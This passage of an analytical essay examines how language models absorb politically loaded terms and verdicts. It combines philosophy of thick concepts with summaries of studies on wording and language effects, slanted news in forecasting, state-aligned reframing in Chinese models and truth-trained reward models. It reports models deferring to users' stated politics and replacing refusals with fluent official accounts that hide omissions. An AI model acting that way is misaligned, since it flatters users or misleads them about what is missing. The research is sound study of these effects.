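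The main measure can't show that either, because it records only which of two answers is more favourable. A model could score higher by forgetting a famine, praising a leader, or using a kinder name for the same institution. It could even become more favourable while learning more facts. For example, Chinese state media reported accurately that the National People's Congress gave Xi a third term as president in March 2023 by 2,952 votes to none. A model trained on that report a thousand times might recall the vote perfectly and also describe it as a sign of unity. To find out whether a model had gained or lost facts, researchers would have to ask it factual questions with known answers before and after the same training, and score its accuracy separately from its tone.

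Waight and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know how closely their experiment resembles the training of commercial models. Llama 2 was trained on so little Chinese that a few thousand articles could probably influence it more than they would influence a model trained on a large amount of Chinese. Repeating the experiment with Llama 3.1 partly addresses this, but that model is also old now. Their evidence from commercial models is a correlation across 37 countries, each home to most speakers of its language. The less free a country's press was, the more favourably the models tended to describe its government in the local language compared with English.

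*It's the humans, not the data* (2026) argues that geopolitical bias originates in post-training, while *Mapping Geopolitical Bias in 11 Large Language Models* (2025) links it to the training text, because all 11 of its models leaned further towards China in Mandarin, wherever their developers were based. The two explanations are compatible. All seven pretrained models in *It's the humans, not the data* leaned at least slightly further towards China in Chinese before any post-training. In the Llama experiment, the tilt from scripted news remained after standard post-training in English, but a developer who specifically rewarded or penalised praise of a government could change the result in either direction.

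## Understanding a verdict without sharing it

A model trained on thousands of scripted articles can learn what an official will praise. A historian can learn the same thing from those articles without agreeing with any of them. Philosophers disagree about how much such a reader can understand, because people who use a thick term normally take a side by using it.

### Williams's observer

Bernard Williams described an anthropologist studying a community whose thick terms have no equivalent in her own language. She learns which acts its members will apply a term to, including new ones, without adopting their values. But Williams says she has to "grasp imaginatively" what the term is for (quoted in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy).

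Historians can understand the verdict in an official term without sharing it. East German officials called leaving the country without permission *Republikflucht*, a word modelled on the German for military desertion. A historian can say which departures the officials would have counted as *Republikflucht*, and why they thought it shameful, without thinking that anyone who climbed the Berlin Wall did wrong. Moore (2003), in *Williams on Ethics, Knowledge, and Reflection*, compares this to the difference between using a word and mentioning it. "Cats have four legs" uses the word "cats", while "'Cats' has four letters" only mentions it. Similarly, the historian can mention the officials' concept without using it to judge anyone.

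Williams also claimed that "reflection can destroy knowledge". He imagined a "hypertraditional" society, as uniform and unreflective as a society could be, whose members judge acts only in thick terms. If they correctly judge that an act falls under one of these terms, and do so because of what the act was like, Williams was willing to call that knowledge. Then they begin to ask whether this is a good way to judge acts at all, and they discover that a belief behind the term is false, such as a belief that it marks a genetic difference. They give the term up, and while they remember why, they can't go back to making those judgements, even though they can still see that the old ones were knowledge.

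Moore finds a parallel in tense. In 1950 people knew that nobody had ever walked on the moon. We can see that they knew it, but we can no longer truthfully say "Nobody has ever walked on the moon." "Before 1969, nobody had ever walked on the moon" comes close, but Moore doubts that it expresses the same knowledge, since what people knew in 1950 had nothing to do with 1969.

Williams's claim is less striking for words that people can divide into a description and a verdict. If *Republikflucht* meant leaving East Germany without permission, plus condemnation, then "he left without permission" still expresses what the official knew. Moore agrees that if all thick terms were like this, Williams would have found only a "needlessly paradoxical way of putting something innocuous", but Williams denied that they were. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that people who reject an outlook may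 keep its concepts but stop using them, or give them a new point, as the campaigners for women's votes did with "suffragette".

An outsider may also have reason to say that the community's judgement was always false. The philosopher Allan Gibbard invented "gopa" as a term of praise in such a society. If "gopa" entails "good", an outsider who thinks an act called gopa isn't good must deny that it is gopa, and so must also deny that anyone ever knew it was. Williams's answer was that people who have no concept of "good" can't be implying it. That answer doesn't apply to modern governments, whose ministers have thin words such as "good" and often use them alongside "terrorist".

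### Engaged and disengaged grasp

The historian and the East German official could agree about every case of *Republikflucht* and still grasp the concept differently. *Maxims and thick ethical concepts* (Moore, 2006) distinguishes between a disengaged and an engaged grasp of a thick concept. Someone with a disengaged grasp can recognise when the term applies and understand people who use it. Someone with an engaged grasp can also do this, but is prepared to apply the term themselves because they share the concerns that give it its point.

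An official who lost faith in the East German state could have gone from an engaged to a disengaged grasp of the word overnight and still known which departures it covered. Much of what Williams called losing a concept looks, in Moore's terms, like losing an engaged grasp of it.

John McDowell's disentangling argument requires a learner to see a term's evaluative point, but it allows for a disengaged grasp of the term. McDowell's outsider has no sense of what the community admires. The Stanford Encyclopedia's example is somebody who can't engage with a sexual morality even in imagination. Williams's anthropologist can imaginatively engage with values she doesn't share, so she isn't a counterexample to McDowell.

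Imagining the point of a term does seem to be enough to apply it. In 2019 Li Yuan reported in the New York Times on Beyondsoft, a Chinese company that screened online content for other firms. It had to teach young employees about the 1989 Tiananmen crackdown so they could recognise and delete allusions to it. The employees needed to know what the government objected to, but didn't have to object to it themselves.

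R. M. Hare thought that an outsider could manage with even less, by noticing how new cases resemble old ones. That is plausible for the Russian government's use of "separatist", which follows its territorial claims, but less so for "stability", where a learner has to guess which small protests will alarm officials. A learner who imagines officials as more fearful than they are will expect them to treat every strike as a threat, and will need correcting.

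Imagining the point of a concept doesn't commit anyone to acting on it. Moore holds that people can't use a thick ethical concept without taking on practical commitments, but he makes an exception for people who have given up the concept, who can still make judgements with it "as part of playing a rôle".

### Models as role-players

A pretrained model can continue a report by ARY News or one by Anadolu, each in its own vocabulary. Like Williams's observer, it has learned how several communities use their words, and nothing in its training required it to choose between them. Jacob Andreas gave an early demonstration of this with a small network that inferred what type of author had written an artificial encyclopedia entry. In post-training, developers then reward the model for responding as a helpful assistant, and most users interact only with that character.

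Murray Shanahan, Kyle McDonell and Laria Reynolds developed this picture in *Role Play with Large Language Models* (2023). They suggest describing a chatbot as playing a character, so that people can say what the character believes without claiming that the underlying model believes it. In one example, a user asks a chatbot to think of an object and tries to guess it with yes-or-no questions. A person playing honestly would have one object in mind from the start, but if the user gives up and regenerates the final answer several times, the chatbot may name a different object each time, all consistent with its earlier replies.

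If a chatbot is playing a character when it writes "terrorists attacked the camp", a different prompt could bring out a character that says "militants". This would explain why the same model can write both a minister's speech and a separatist's reply to it.

A pretrained model may differ from Williams's observer in one respect. The historian's grasp of *Republikflucht* is disengaged because she has values of her own and they don't support the word. An actor who plays an East German official also has his own views outside the role. A pretrained model may have no outlook apart from those in the texts it can continue. In that case, calling its grasp disengaged would mean only that it doesn't share the values behind the word.

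Some would say that "endorsing" a verdict has no clear meaning for a model. People who endorse a verdict are usually ready to act on it and to defend it even when doing so puts them at a disadvantage. A chatbot that answers one question and retains nothing afterwards does neither, so the objection seems right about a single answer. It matters less for a system that screens visa applications or removes posts, because that system's verdicts have effects whether or not anything inside it resembles approval.

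Researchers can avoid the word "endorse" by asking how a model behaves:

- Does it use the term unprompted? If a user asks what happened at the Rangers' camp in Karachi, does the answer say "terrorists"?
- Does it draw the term's consequences? If two case files differ only in calling the prisoner a terrorist or a militant, does it recommend a longer sentence for the terrorist?
- Does it keep the verdict without the word? If the file describes what the prisoner did and gives him no label, does it still condemn him?

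If a model recommends the longer sentence but stops condemning the prisoner once the label is gone, it is following what Dummett called the consequence rule, and its condemnation depends on the word. An East German official with an engaged grasp would have condemned an unauthorised departure whatever it was called. A model comes closest to that kind of grasp if it condemns the same conduct however the file describes it.

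A model could still meet all three criteria while playing a character for one conversation, so researchers need to repeat the questions with different users and in different languages. Two recent studies varied some of these conditions, though neither was designed to test for endorsement.

### Changing the words in a question

Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *Framing the Narrative*, tested whether a model's political answers depend on the vocabulary of the question. They asked ten models about ten disputed topics in the United States, Britain and Australia, including gun control, abortion and the wars in Gaza and Ukraine. Seven of the models were open-weight, meaning anyone can download their parameters, and three were closed. The researchers called their question set POLI-SHIFT and registered their predictions before collecting data.

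In the part of their experiment on contested terms, Macmillan-Scott and colleagues used pairs of questions about the same policy, worded in the vocabulary of opposite sides. For example, one question was about British military aid to "the Ukrainian government" in response to "Russia's unprovoked invasion", and the other was about aid to "the Kiev regime" in response to "Russia's special military operation". The models either rated their agreement on a five-point scale or wrote up to 50 words, which three of the ten models then scored on the same scale. The researchers asked each question five times.

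On average, each model's answers moved towards the side whose vocabulary the question used. Across all ten models and both formats, the average difference was 0.74 points. The researchers also counted reversals, in which the two versions of a question produced answers on opposite sides of the neutral midpoint.

| Models | Pairs reversed, multiple choice | Pairs reversed, written answers | Average |
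|---|---|---|---|
| Seven open-weight | 24.0% | 9.8% | 16.9% |
| Three closed | 7.3% | 1.2% | 4.2% |

The closed models differed greatly from one another. OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna reversed 20.9% of its multiple-choice pairs, close to the open-weight average, while Claude Haiku 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite each reversed at most 0.9%, so being closed doesn't explain much by itself. The 9.8% figure is also less certain than it looks, because it ranged from 7.8% to 20.5% when the researchers relied on one scoring model at a time.

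Macmillan-Scott and colleagues stress that the swapped terms aren't strict synonyms, and that their different presuppositions are part of what they were testing. In the Ukraine pair, "unprovoked" makes a claim about how the war began, and "regime" casts doubt on the government's right to rule. If a model's answers follow each question's presuppositions, they can differ between the two versions without being inconsistent. The experiment therefore shows that loaded wording changes answers, but it can't isolate the effect of the verdict, because the wording can change the description too.

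The multiple-choice format makes this harder to interpret. Someone who supports aid to Ukraine but objects to "the Kiev regime" might disagree with the whole sentence, much as Oscar Wilde refused the word "blasphemous". The scale would record this as opposition to aid. In a written answer, the same person could support the aid and correct the wording. That may be one reason written answers reversed less often, although the formats differ in other ways.

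The effect was largest for Gaza (1.10 points) and gun control (1.01), and smallest for immigration (0.28), even though "illegal" and "undocumented" are among the best-known loaded words in American politics. Developers may have trained models to treat the two words alike because the pair is so well known, but the experiment didn't test this.

The models' multiple-choice answers often depended on the wording, but they were fairly stable when the wording stayed the same. Over the five repetitions, Qwen 3.6 27B contradicted itself in 10.9% of cases with contested terms, and the other models did so in 8.7% or fewer. In the guessing game, by contrast, a chatbot may name a new object each time.

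In another part of the experiment, the questions contained political assumptions. One asked how immigrants contribute more in taxes than they receive in benefits, and another asked how immigration depresses wages. These assumptions had an average effect of 1.14 points, larger than that of contested terms. But part of the effect may be models answering the question as asked, since an answer to the wages question will probably explain how immigration might depress them.

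The researchers also kept neutral survey questions fixed and added a short description of the user. Falcon 3 was too costly to run, and Gemini gave usable ratings for only 59% of the prompts. In the remaining eight models, answers for self-described liberals and conservatives differed by 0.61 to 1.48 points. Race, gender, age and education made little difference. Because these questions contained no contested terms, the models must have been responding to what users said about their politics.

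### Changing the language of a question

The language people write in also reveals something about them. Chupilkin (2026), in *Geopolitical Divisions Across Languages in Large Language Models*, put 20 statements about the war in Ukraine to GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 112 languages. The statements came in ten pairs, one favouring Russia's case and one favouring Ukraine's. In one pair, for example, the first statement was that Russia's historical ties to Crimea gave it a legitimate basis for claiming the peninsula, and the other was that Ukraine's recognised borders gave Ukraine one. Each model rated its agreement with each statement ten times in every language, for a total of 67,200 ratings.

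Chupilkin subtracted average agreement with the pro-Ukrainian statements from average agreement with the pro-Russian ones. The score can range from −100 to 100, and a negative score means the answers favoured Ukraine.

| Language | Balance |
|---|---|
| Ukrainian | −70.49 |
| Swedish | −53.87 |
| Russian | −44.97 |
| Mandarin Chinese | −42.72 |
| Sango (Central African Republic) | −27.31 |

The combined answers favoured Ukraine in all 112 languages, though how strongly depended on the language. Chupilkin also matched countries to their official languages. Countries whose languages produced answers more favourable to Russia tended to have publics with a better opinion of Russia (a correlation of 0.57 across 35 countries) and to give Ukraine less aid relative to the size of their economies (−0.71 across 41 donors). The correlation with votes at the United Nations was weaker, at 0.38.

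Some of the differences may come from how well the models handle each language. If a model understood none of the statements and rated them all the same, its balance would be zero, which is more favourable to Russia than the score for any language Chupilkin tested. Little online text is in Sango, so its score may partly reflect poor comprehension. Chupilkin also used only automatic checks on the translations. Neither problem is likely to explain much of the 25-point gap between Russian and Ukrainian, since models are trained on large amounts of text in both.

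The questions in Russian didn't get the most pro-Russian answers, possibly because several statements on both sides refer to a "war" or an "invasion", words that Russia's media regulator had ordered outlets to avoid. If the translations kept these words, the Russian questions would have sounded as if someone outside the Kremlin's control had written them, even when they defended its case.

Chupilkin suggests that governments' wartime messages entered the training text in different proportions in different languages. Waight and colleagues' experiment with scripted Chinese news makes this plausible, but Chupilkin didn't trace any message through the training data. Ordinary people's opinions could have produced the same pattern, since Swedes who support Ukraine write in Swedish whether or not any government is trying to persuade them.

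### Settled verdict, imitation or deference

The two studies are compatible with three accounts of what a model does with a loaded term. It may apply a settled verdict, imitate the people who usually write in that vocabulary or language, or give the answer that someone with the user's apparent views would like.

The answers on Ukraine look partly settled, because they favoured the same side in every language. The answers Claude Haiku 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite gave in the multiple-choice test also look partly settled, because contested terms changed the strength of those answers but almost never the side they favoured. A settled verdict can't fully explain the answers of the open-weight models, which changed sides in about one pair in six.

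Imitation would explain the effect of contested terms without any further training, since a model that predicts text well learns that "the Kiev regime" seldom comes before an argument for arming Ukraine. Deference more naturally explains the effect of a user's stated ideology. Earlier studies found that post-training on people's ratings can make models agree with users more, because raters tend to prefer answers that match their own views. But the prompts began with sentences such as "I am a Black man in my 40s", stated an ideology, and then asked "Do you favor, oppose...", so a model might instead have taken them as requests to answer as the person described.

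Imitation and deference are hard to tell apart because the user is usually the one who wrote the loaded word. Researchers could separate them by having a user paste in an article about a group of prisoners and say they disagree with the article's view of the group. The table shows how advice about the prisoners should change when the loaded word is "terrorists" instead of "militants".

| Explanation | The user's own question contains the word | The article contains the word, and the user disagrees with it |
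|---|---|---|
| Settled verdict | No change | No change |
| Imitation of whoever wrote the word | Harsher | Harsher |
| Deference to the user | Harsher | No change, or milder |

Neither study ran this test. Macmillan-Scott and colleagues tested contested terms and users' stated views separately rather than against each other. They also tested only post-trained models, and they note that finding the cause would require comparing the same model before and after post-training. If the model shifted just as much with the wording before post-training, training on users' preferences couldn't be the main cause.

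The language of the question raises the same problem, since a question in Russian suggests both a Russian writer and a Russian reader. But millions of Ukrainians speak Russian as their first language. If a user wrote in Russian and mentioned living in Kharkiv, a model that deferred to its users should score more in Ukraine's favour than the −44.97 Chupilkin reports for Russian. A model that only imitated Russian-language text should stay close to that score.

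## When a model's facts and its verdicts come apart

Chupilkin's scores, like those from POLI-SHIFT, measure which side a model's answers favour, but not whether those answers are accurate. Other researchers have studied accuracy and slant together.

If a model's wording can change while its accuracy stays the same, penalising its errors will do little to change the wording. If slanted wording makes a model less accurate, penalising errors should also reduce the slant. If training a model to be accurate changes which political statements it prefers, the model probably doesn't store facts and political preferences separately, though the change isn't necessarily an improvement. Some evidence supports each of these patterns, and one study can support more than one.

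### A model that had seen the outcomes

On Polymarket, an online prediction market, people trade contracts that pay one dollar if an event happens and nothing otherwise. If a contract on Russia capturing a town by a certain date trades at seven cents, the traders together put the chance at about 7%. In *Belief Propagation in LLM World Models*, Khandoga, Kostiuk and colleagues (2026) used 111 such markets about Ukraine from January 2025 to January 2026. Of these, 65 were about whether one side would control a place by a given date, and 46 were about diplomacy, including negotiations and sanctions.

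The researchers picked about eight dates in each market and gave four models information from before each date. The models predicted the contract's price at several times up to seven days later, making about 93,000 predictions in all. Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5-mini had no training text from after the events. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview did, so it could have learned how the battles ended.

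It did forecast better. When it was given only a summary of the market and its current price, its average error on the territorial markets was 10.4% smaller than the error from always predicting no change in price. Gemini 2.5 Flash's error was 5.3% smaller, and the other two models' errors were larger.

The researchers also counted words in 444 of the explanations that the models wrote with their forecasts, one per model for each market. The model that had seen the outcomes described Russia in terms of success ("advance", "gains", "momentum") 14.1 times as often as in terms of failure. Its ratio for Ukraine was 1.6. The other three models had ratios between 6.8 and 9.0 for Russia. The four models wrote 60 passages about what would follow if Russia succeeded, and none about what would follow if Ukraine did. The model that had seen the outcomes wrote 37 of the 60.

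Russia failed to capture most of these places in time. Only three of the 65 territorial markets resolved "yes". The model with the best information about those failures also used the most one-sided language about Russian success, which is good evidence that a model's wording can differ from its forecasts.

The word counts are weaker evidence about verdicts. Most importantly, describing an army as successful isn't the same as approving of it, and a Ukrainian officer asking for reinforcements would use many of the same words. "Advance" was also often accurate, since Russia was on the offensive for most of 2025 and did take ground, and an army can advance for months without capturing a town by a contract's deadline. Many of the questions were about Russian capture, so any explanation had to cover it. Word matching can also count "Russia is unlikely to capture the town" as language of success.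 Khandoga and colleagues checked their matches by hand and offer the counts only as an illustration.

### The same subjects in three voices

A more direct test is to have a model write about the same subjects for different political audiences. In *LLMpedia*, Saeed and Razniewski (2026) had GPT-5-mini, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.3 70B write encyclopedia articles from memory. In one part of the project, each model wrote about ancient Babylon, the US civil rights movement and Dutch colonisation in Southeast Asia under three personas. The models were told to use a neutral, evidence-based style for the first, to pay attention to inequality and marginalised people for the second, and to emphasise tradition and established institutions for the third. This produced about 27,000 articles.

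They measured facts and phrasing separately. For the facts, another model extracted up to ten claims from an article, leaving out opinions, and compared each with Wikipedia's article on the subject. It labelled each claim supported, refuted, or impossible to settle from that evidence. Precision is the share of supported claims among those either supported or refuted. If seven claims are supported, one is refuted and two are unsettled, precision is 7/8, or 87.5%.

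For the phrasing, a simple program counted words from fixed lists. The results for Dutch colonisation show how differently the two measures behaved:

| | Conservative | Left-leaning | Neutral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words critical of colonial rule, per 1,000 | 2.1 | 3.5 | 2.4 |
| Words favourable to colonial rule, per 1,000 | 3.8 | 2.4 | 2.9 |
| Precision, GPT-5-mini | 99.3% | 98.9% | 98.2% |
| Precision, DeepSeek-V3 | 96.0% | 97.0% | 94.7% |
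| Precision, Llama 3.3 70B | 96.7% | 94.7% | 94.2% |

Changing the persona changed a model's precision by at most 3.6 percentage points across all three topics. The personas also affected phrasing much less when the subject had little to do with politics. On quantum physics, only one vocabulary difference was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons, compared with 37 on the three main topics.

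This supports the view that a verdict can change while the facts stay about the same, but some of the change in vocabulary wasn't a change of verdict. The conservative instruction told the models to write in terms of "stability", which is on the list of words favourable to colonial rule, so a model could raise its score by repeating its instructions. The critical list includes "massacre", "slavery" and "forced", which describe events as well as condemning them. In 1740, for example, Dutch soldiers and townspeople killed thousands of ethnic Chinese in Batavia, now Jakarta. An article that mentions the massacre scores as more critical than one that leaves it out, but it also contains one more true fact.

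Precision can't show that kind of difference, because it doesn't account for what an article omits. It also excludes claims that Wikipedia can neither confirm nor refute. For GPT-5-mini on Dutch colonisation, those made up 19.4% of claims under the conservative persona and 27.9% under the left-leaning one. When they are counted, Wikipedia supported about 80% of the conservative persona's claims but only about 71% of the left-leaning persona's. The extra unconfirmed claims could be errors or true statements about people whom Wikipedia covers poorly. The precision figures also come from only 54 to 90 articles for each combination of model, topic and persona.

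The experiment shows that the same model can make nearly equally accurate claims when it plays a critic of Dutch rule and when it plays someone more favourable to it, so a test of factual precision would hardly distinguish the two personas. The experiment can't show which verdict the model would convey without a persona, because a persona is a role the model plays on request.

### News that changes a forecast

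In the prediction-market study, slanted text did seem to affect accuracy. Khandoga and colleagues repeated the forecasts with different information in the prompt. The table compares each model's error on territorial markets seven days ahead with that of the forecaster who expects no change. A negative number means the model did better.

| Model | Market summary and price | Summary, price and English news | Those plus price chart, war map and traders' comments |
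|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | −5.3% | −1.6% | +1.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +3.5% | +5.9% | +15.5% |
| GPT-5-mini | +12.9% | +16.9% | +19.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview (had seen outcomes) | −10.4% | −9.6% | −9.4% |

Every model did worse with the news than without it, though the model that had seen the outcomes hardly changed. The increases in error from the full set of English material weren't statistically significant after the researchers corrected for multiple tests. There is stronger evidence that this material moved forecasts towards Russian capture, by 2.4 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 1.4 points for GPT-5-mini. Flash moved by half a point, which could be chance.

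When the material moved a forecast towards capture, the move was wrong 64% to 72% of the time, depending on the model. The model that had seen the outcomes had the highest rate, 72%. The researchers conclude that the errors came mainly from the English text, since having seen the outcomes didn't reduce them.

That conclusion is less secure than it looks, because it relies on comparing the error rate with 50%. Of the 65 contracts, 62 ended up worthless, so their prices had to fall to zero at some point. If prices fell in 65% of the weeks in the sample, anyone who raised forecasts at random would be wrong about 65% of the time. This would affect all four models equally and might explain why their error rates were so similar. The average shift towards capture is better evidence, because it compares forecasts by the same model for the same markets.

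The standard for judging the forecasts is also imperfect. Only three of the 65 markets ended in a Russian capture, so the researchers scored the models mostly against later market prices. Those prices overestimated the actual capture rate by 3.5 points, so a forecast that was higher than the later price was probably even further from the truth. But the size of that error is uncertain with so few captures, since three more would have doubled the rate from 4.6% to 9.2%.

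Polymarket decided who controlled a town partly from maps by the Ukrainian group DeepState and the Institute for the Study of War, an American think tank. The Institute's reports were also in the news that the models read, so the same source informed the forecasts and helped to settle them. This is a milder version of the problem in the invented forecasting example, where the agency's own reports could be used to decide whether its label was correct.

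Models predicted the direction of the price correctly 50.9% of the time when they cited the institute, 61.8% when they didn't, and 61.9% when they cited Russian officials. The researchers suggest that the models discounted what Russian officials said because the text presented it as a claim, but took the institute's analysis at face value. The gap may also arise because models cited the institute more often in markets that were harder to predict.

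Adding Ukrainian military sources reduced the lean towards capture by 0.1 to 0.3 points. These sources included the Ukrainian General Staff and serving commanders, who also have a side, so one slant may have partly offset another. On diplomatic questions, the same sources made the two Gemini 2.5 models' errors nearly 6% larger.

The experiment supports the view that framing can distort a model's beliefs about events, though the effect was small. A consistent lean accounted for only 2% to 9% of the models' squared error. The researchers changed only the prompt text and didn't train the models on the outcomes, so the experiment can't show whether a model penalized for each bad forecast would learn to discount the news. The log losses in the invented example suggest that it would, at least for questions that independent observers settle.

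Knowing what other people value can also improve a forecast. One contract was on whether Volodymyr Zelensky, Ukraine's president, would wear a suit before June. Three models put the chance at 91% to 95%, on the grounds that he would dress formally for the pope's funeral. The model that had seen the outcomes put it at 33%. Zelensky had worn military-style clothes since the 2022 invasion as a political statement, and the three models seem not to have accounted for what the clothes meant to him. They could have done so without sharing his view, which is the kind of disengaged grasp that Moore described.

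### Less refusal and more official framing

A government's slant can also appear in what a model leaves out or renames. *How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested nine open-weight models that accept images and text, seven of them Chinese. For most questions, the models had to describe a photograph, such as the one of a man standing in front of tanks in Beijing in 1989. Other questions named a subject without a picture. The researchers asked every question in Chinese and English and collected 21,708 answers.

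Two other models, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, judged each answer separately on several points, including whether it refused, whether it was factually complete and correct, and whether its framing was state-aligned. Framing is state-aligned if it advances a government's official account, even if the answer also contains true facts. Calling a documented detention camp a "vocational training" centre counted as state-aligned, but reporting that a court had convicted someone of "inciting subversion" didn't if the answer added no praise or blame. The figures below are from Claude Opus 4.7 unless another judge is named.

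The most striking result concerns four successive releases of Qwen, a family of models from the Chinese company Alibaba:

| Model | Parameters | State-aligned framing | Refusal | Median length of answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL | 7 billion | 4.8% | 9.0% | 203 characters |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 7 billion | 7.2% | 5.4% | 328 characters |
| Qwen3-VL | 8 billion | 21.4% | 2.0% | 893 characters |
| Qwen3.5 | 9 billion | 33.0% | 4.6% | 806 characters |

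Yang and colleagues describe this as censorship moving from a visible form to an invisible one, because a user who gets a fluent official account may not realize that something is missing, as they would with a refusal. That worry is reasonable, but most of the new state-aligned framing must have replaced answers that were neither refusals nor state-aligned. Between the oldest and newest models, refusals fell by 4.4 percentage points, while state-aligned framing rose by 28.2.

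Longer answers may explain part of the increase, because they have more room for an official phrase. Suppose every 203 characters had the same independent 4.8% chance of containing one. An answer four times as long would then have a 1 − 0.952⁴, or about 18%, chance of containing at least one. On that rough assumption, length could account for nearly half of the rise to 33.0%.

The releases also differ in size, and the newest has a different architecture. Four models can be ranked in 24 orders, two of which rise or fall steadily, so a perfect trend would arise by chance 8.3% of the time. The researchers suspect that post-training changed between releases. Chinese rules on generative AI may have given developers a reason to change it, but the audit can't separate the effects of post-training changes from those of changes in the pretraining text. All nine models are small (7 to 12 billion parameters),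 and larger commercial models may behave differently.

The size of the gap between Chinese and other models depends on whose labels are used. State-aligned framing was 3.2 times as common in the Chinese models by Claude Opus 4.7's labels, but only 1.6 times as common by GPT-5.5's labels and by the majority view of three human raters on a smaller sample. The audit measured only alignment with the Chinese government, so it couldn't have detected an American model repeating the US government's account of a war.

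### False facts and official framing together

The language of the question changed the framing much more than the factual score. State-aligned framing appeared in 16.0% of answers to Chinese questions and 5.9% of answers to English ones, while factual failures appeared in 85.7% and 83.6%, respectively. Taken alone, these totals suggest that the language changed the verdicts but hardly changed the facts.

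But the factual score was a poor way to detect a change, because an answer passed only if it included every key fact on a list for that subject. A model that correctly described a man in front of some tanks would fail if it didn't mention the crackdown of 1989. As a result, models failed so often in both languages that the number of failures had little room to rise, and the kind of failure is more informative.

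Among state-aligned answers with a factual failure, 57.0% of the failures involved fabricating or relabelling facts, compared with 12.9% among other answers with a factual failure. Most of those other answers left out everything on the list. In one case, a model described a column of tanks on Chang'an Avenue in Beijing as a "military parade" that conveyed "grandeur and national pride". The false description of the tanks as a parade made the verdict about pride sound natural. Evidence about what the photograph shows would correct the description and remove the reason for the verdict.

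The judging rules partly guarantee this connection, however. State-aligned framing included substituting a harmless subject for a sensitive one, and the judges' instructions listed "fabricated replacement" as an example. A single phrase that replaced the tanks with a parade could therefore make an answer count as both official framing and a factual failure. The same judge also assessed both points in one reading, so one assessment may have influenced the other. The gap between 57.0% and 12.9% is large enough that there may be a real connection beyond this overlap, but the figures overstate how much the audit discovered.

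Other examples are harder to divide into fact and verdict. One model called the flag of the Republic of China "a flag of Taiwan Province". Everyone can agree on which flag is in the picture, but calling Taiwan a province takes a position on its status, much as "reunification" does. A place called a "training centre" might really hold classes, in which case the label misleads mainly by omitting that the people there aren't free to leave. A judge who has to mark each answer as factually correct or incorrect must still choose one in such cases.

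The human raters found framing considerably harder to agree on than facts. Three native Chinese speakers labelled the same 200 answers. Any two of them agreed 78.0% of the time on facts and 65.0% on framing. Some agreement would occur by chance, so the researchers used a measure called Gwet's AC1:

AC1 = (*p* − *e*) / (1 − *e*), where *e* = 2*q*(1 − *q*)

Here *p* is the observed agreement, *q* is the share of "yes" labels and *e* is the agreement expected by chance. An AC1 of 1 would mean perfect agreement. For framing, 31.3% of labels were "yes", so *e* is 0.43 and AC1 is (0.65 − 0.43) / 0.57, or 0.39. AC1 is 0.62 for facts and 0.97 for refusal, which is easy to recognise.

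Some of the disagreement over framing may come from the question the raters used. Their rule of thumb was to ask whether "official state media [would] need to edit this response". Answering it means predicting what an institution would do, and even people who know the institution well could expect different edits. Claude Opus 4.7 missed 56% of the answers that most raters judged state-aligned, so the real rates may be higher than the reported ones. But the raters agreed only moderately with one another, so their majority isn't a very reliable standard either.

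The audit also suggests that official framing can work without false facts. From older to newer Qwen models, the share of state-aligned answers containing open endorsement, such as praise for China as a country ruled by law, rose from 47% to 75%, while the share containing substitution or euphemism fell from 74% to 66%. An answer can contain both. The older models gave few state-aligned answers, so the trend may not be real. If it is, training against false descriptions would correct less of the official framing in newer models, because more of that framing would be open approval.

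### Training for truth

In post-training, developers often use a separate model, called a reward model, to rate a chatbot's answers. In *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*, Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024) asked how training a reward model only to rate true statements above false ones affects its political leaning.

The researchers trained reward models from three sizes of Pythia, a family of models whose pretraining text is public. They trained each size on four collections of true and false statements, covering common misconceptions, claims based on Wikipedia, science, and very obvious facts written by other models. Before training, they removed the explicitly political examples they found, which made up about 2% of one collection and less than 1% of the others. They then had the reward models score 13,855 pairs of political statements, each pairing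 a left-leaning and a right-leaning statement on the same topic.

The left-leaning statements had a higher average score in 11 of the 12 combinations of model and collection, and this lean was usually stronger in larger models. Training for truth on facts with almost no political content had apparently changed the reward models' verdicts, giving them political preferences.

The results by topic don't fit very well with the explanation that left-leaning statements in the pairs were more often true. The American left and right disagree about established science on climate change, so a preference for truth should have had a large effect there. But the researchers estimated that the lean to the left was more than three times as strong on labour unions as on climate change. The reward models scored right-leaning statements higher on the death penalty and slightly higher on taxation.

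Writing style could also produce a political lean. If false statements and right-leaning statements both contained more words such as "not", a reward model might learn to give both lower scores. To check this, Fulay and colleagues trained a much simpler program that used only sequences of up to three words. It showed a similar lean when trained on the collection of obvious facts, so style may explain that result. For the other three collections, its preferences had no clear relation to those of the larger models.

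The lean may also have come from pretraining. *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (2025) reports that left-leaning documents were 1.66 to 6.29 times as common as right-leaning ones in the training collections it covers. If left-leaning writers also tend to produce more of the text that resembles an encyclopedia or a science lesson, a model could learn to associate that style with left-leaning views before anyone trains it for truth. Rewarding the style would then also raise the score of left-leaning statements, much as correcting the estimate of attacks changed the condemnation in the two-factor example. Fulay and colleagues didn't test this explanation, and the 2025 paper didn't repeat their experiment.

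The experiment also did not compare truthfulness with any other training objective. Reward models trained to prefer short or grammatical answers might have leaned left too, in which case truth would have had little to do with the lean. The researchers list this as a question for later work. Their models were small even by 2024 standards. GPT-3.5 wrote the political statements, so the pairs may contain quirks of its style.

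Sorting the pairs by what the two sides disagree about would help choose between the explanations. In one pair, the left-leaning statement is that investing in clean energy will create jobs, and the right-leaning one is that subsidies for it waste taxpayers' money. Economists could test much of that disagreement. In another pair, one statement calls for gay people to have the same rights as everyone else, and the other holds that marriage should be only between a man and a woman, a disagreement that no fact about science or geography settles. If training for truth changed the scores only for pairs like the one on energy, it might be correcting the reward model's beliefs about the world. If it changed the scores for the marriage pair just as much, the model would be learning a preference that the true and false statements it was trained on gave no evidence for.

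## Whether neutral wording removes the verdict

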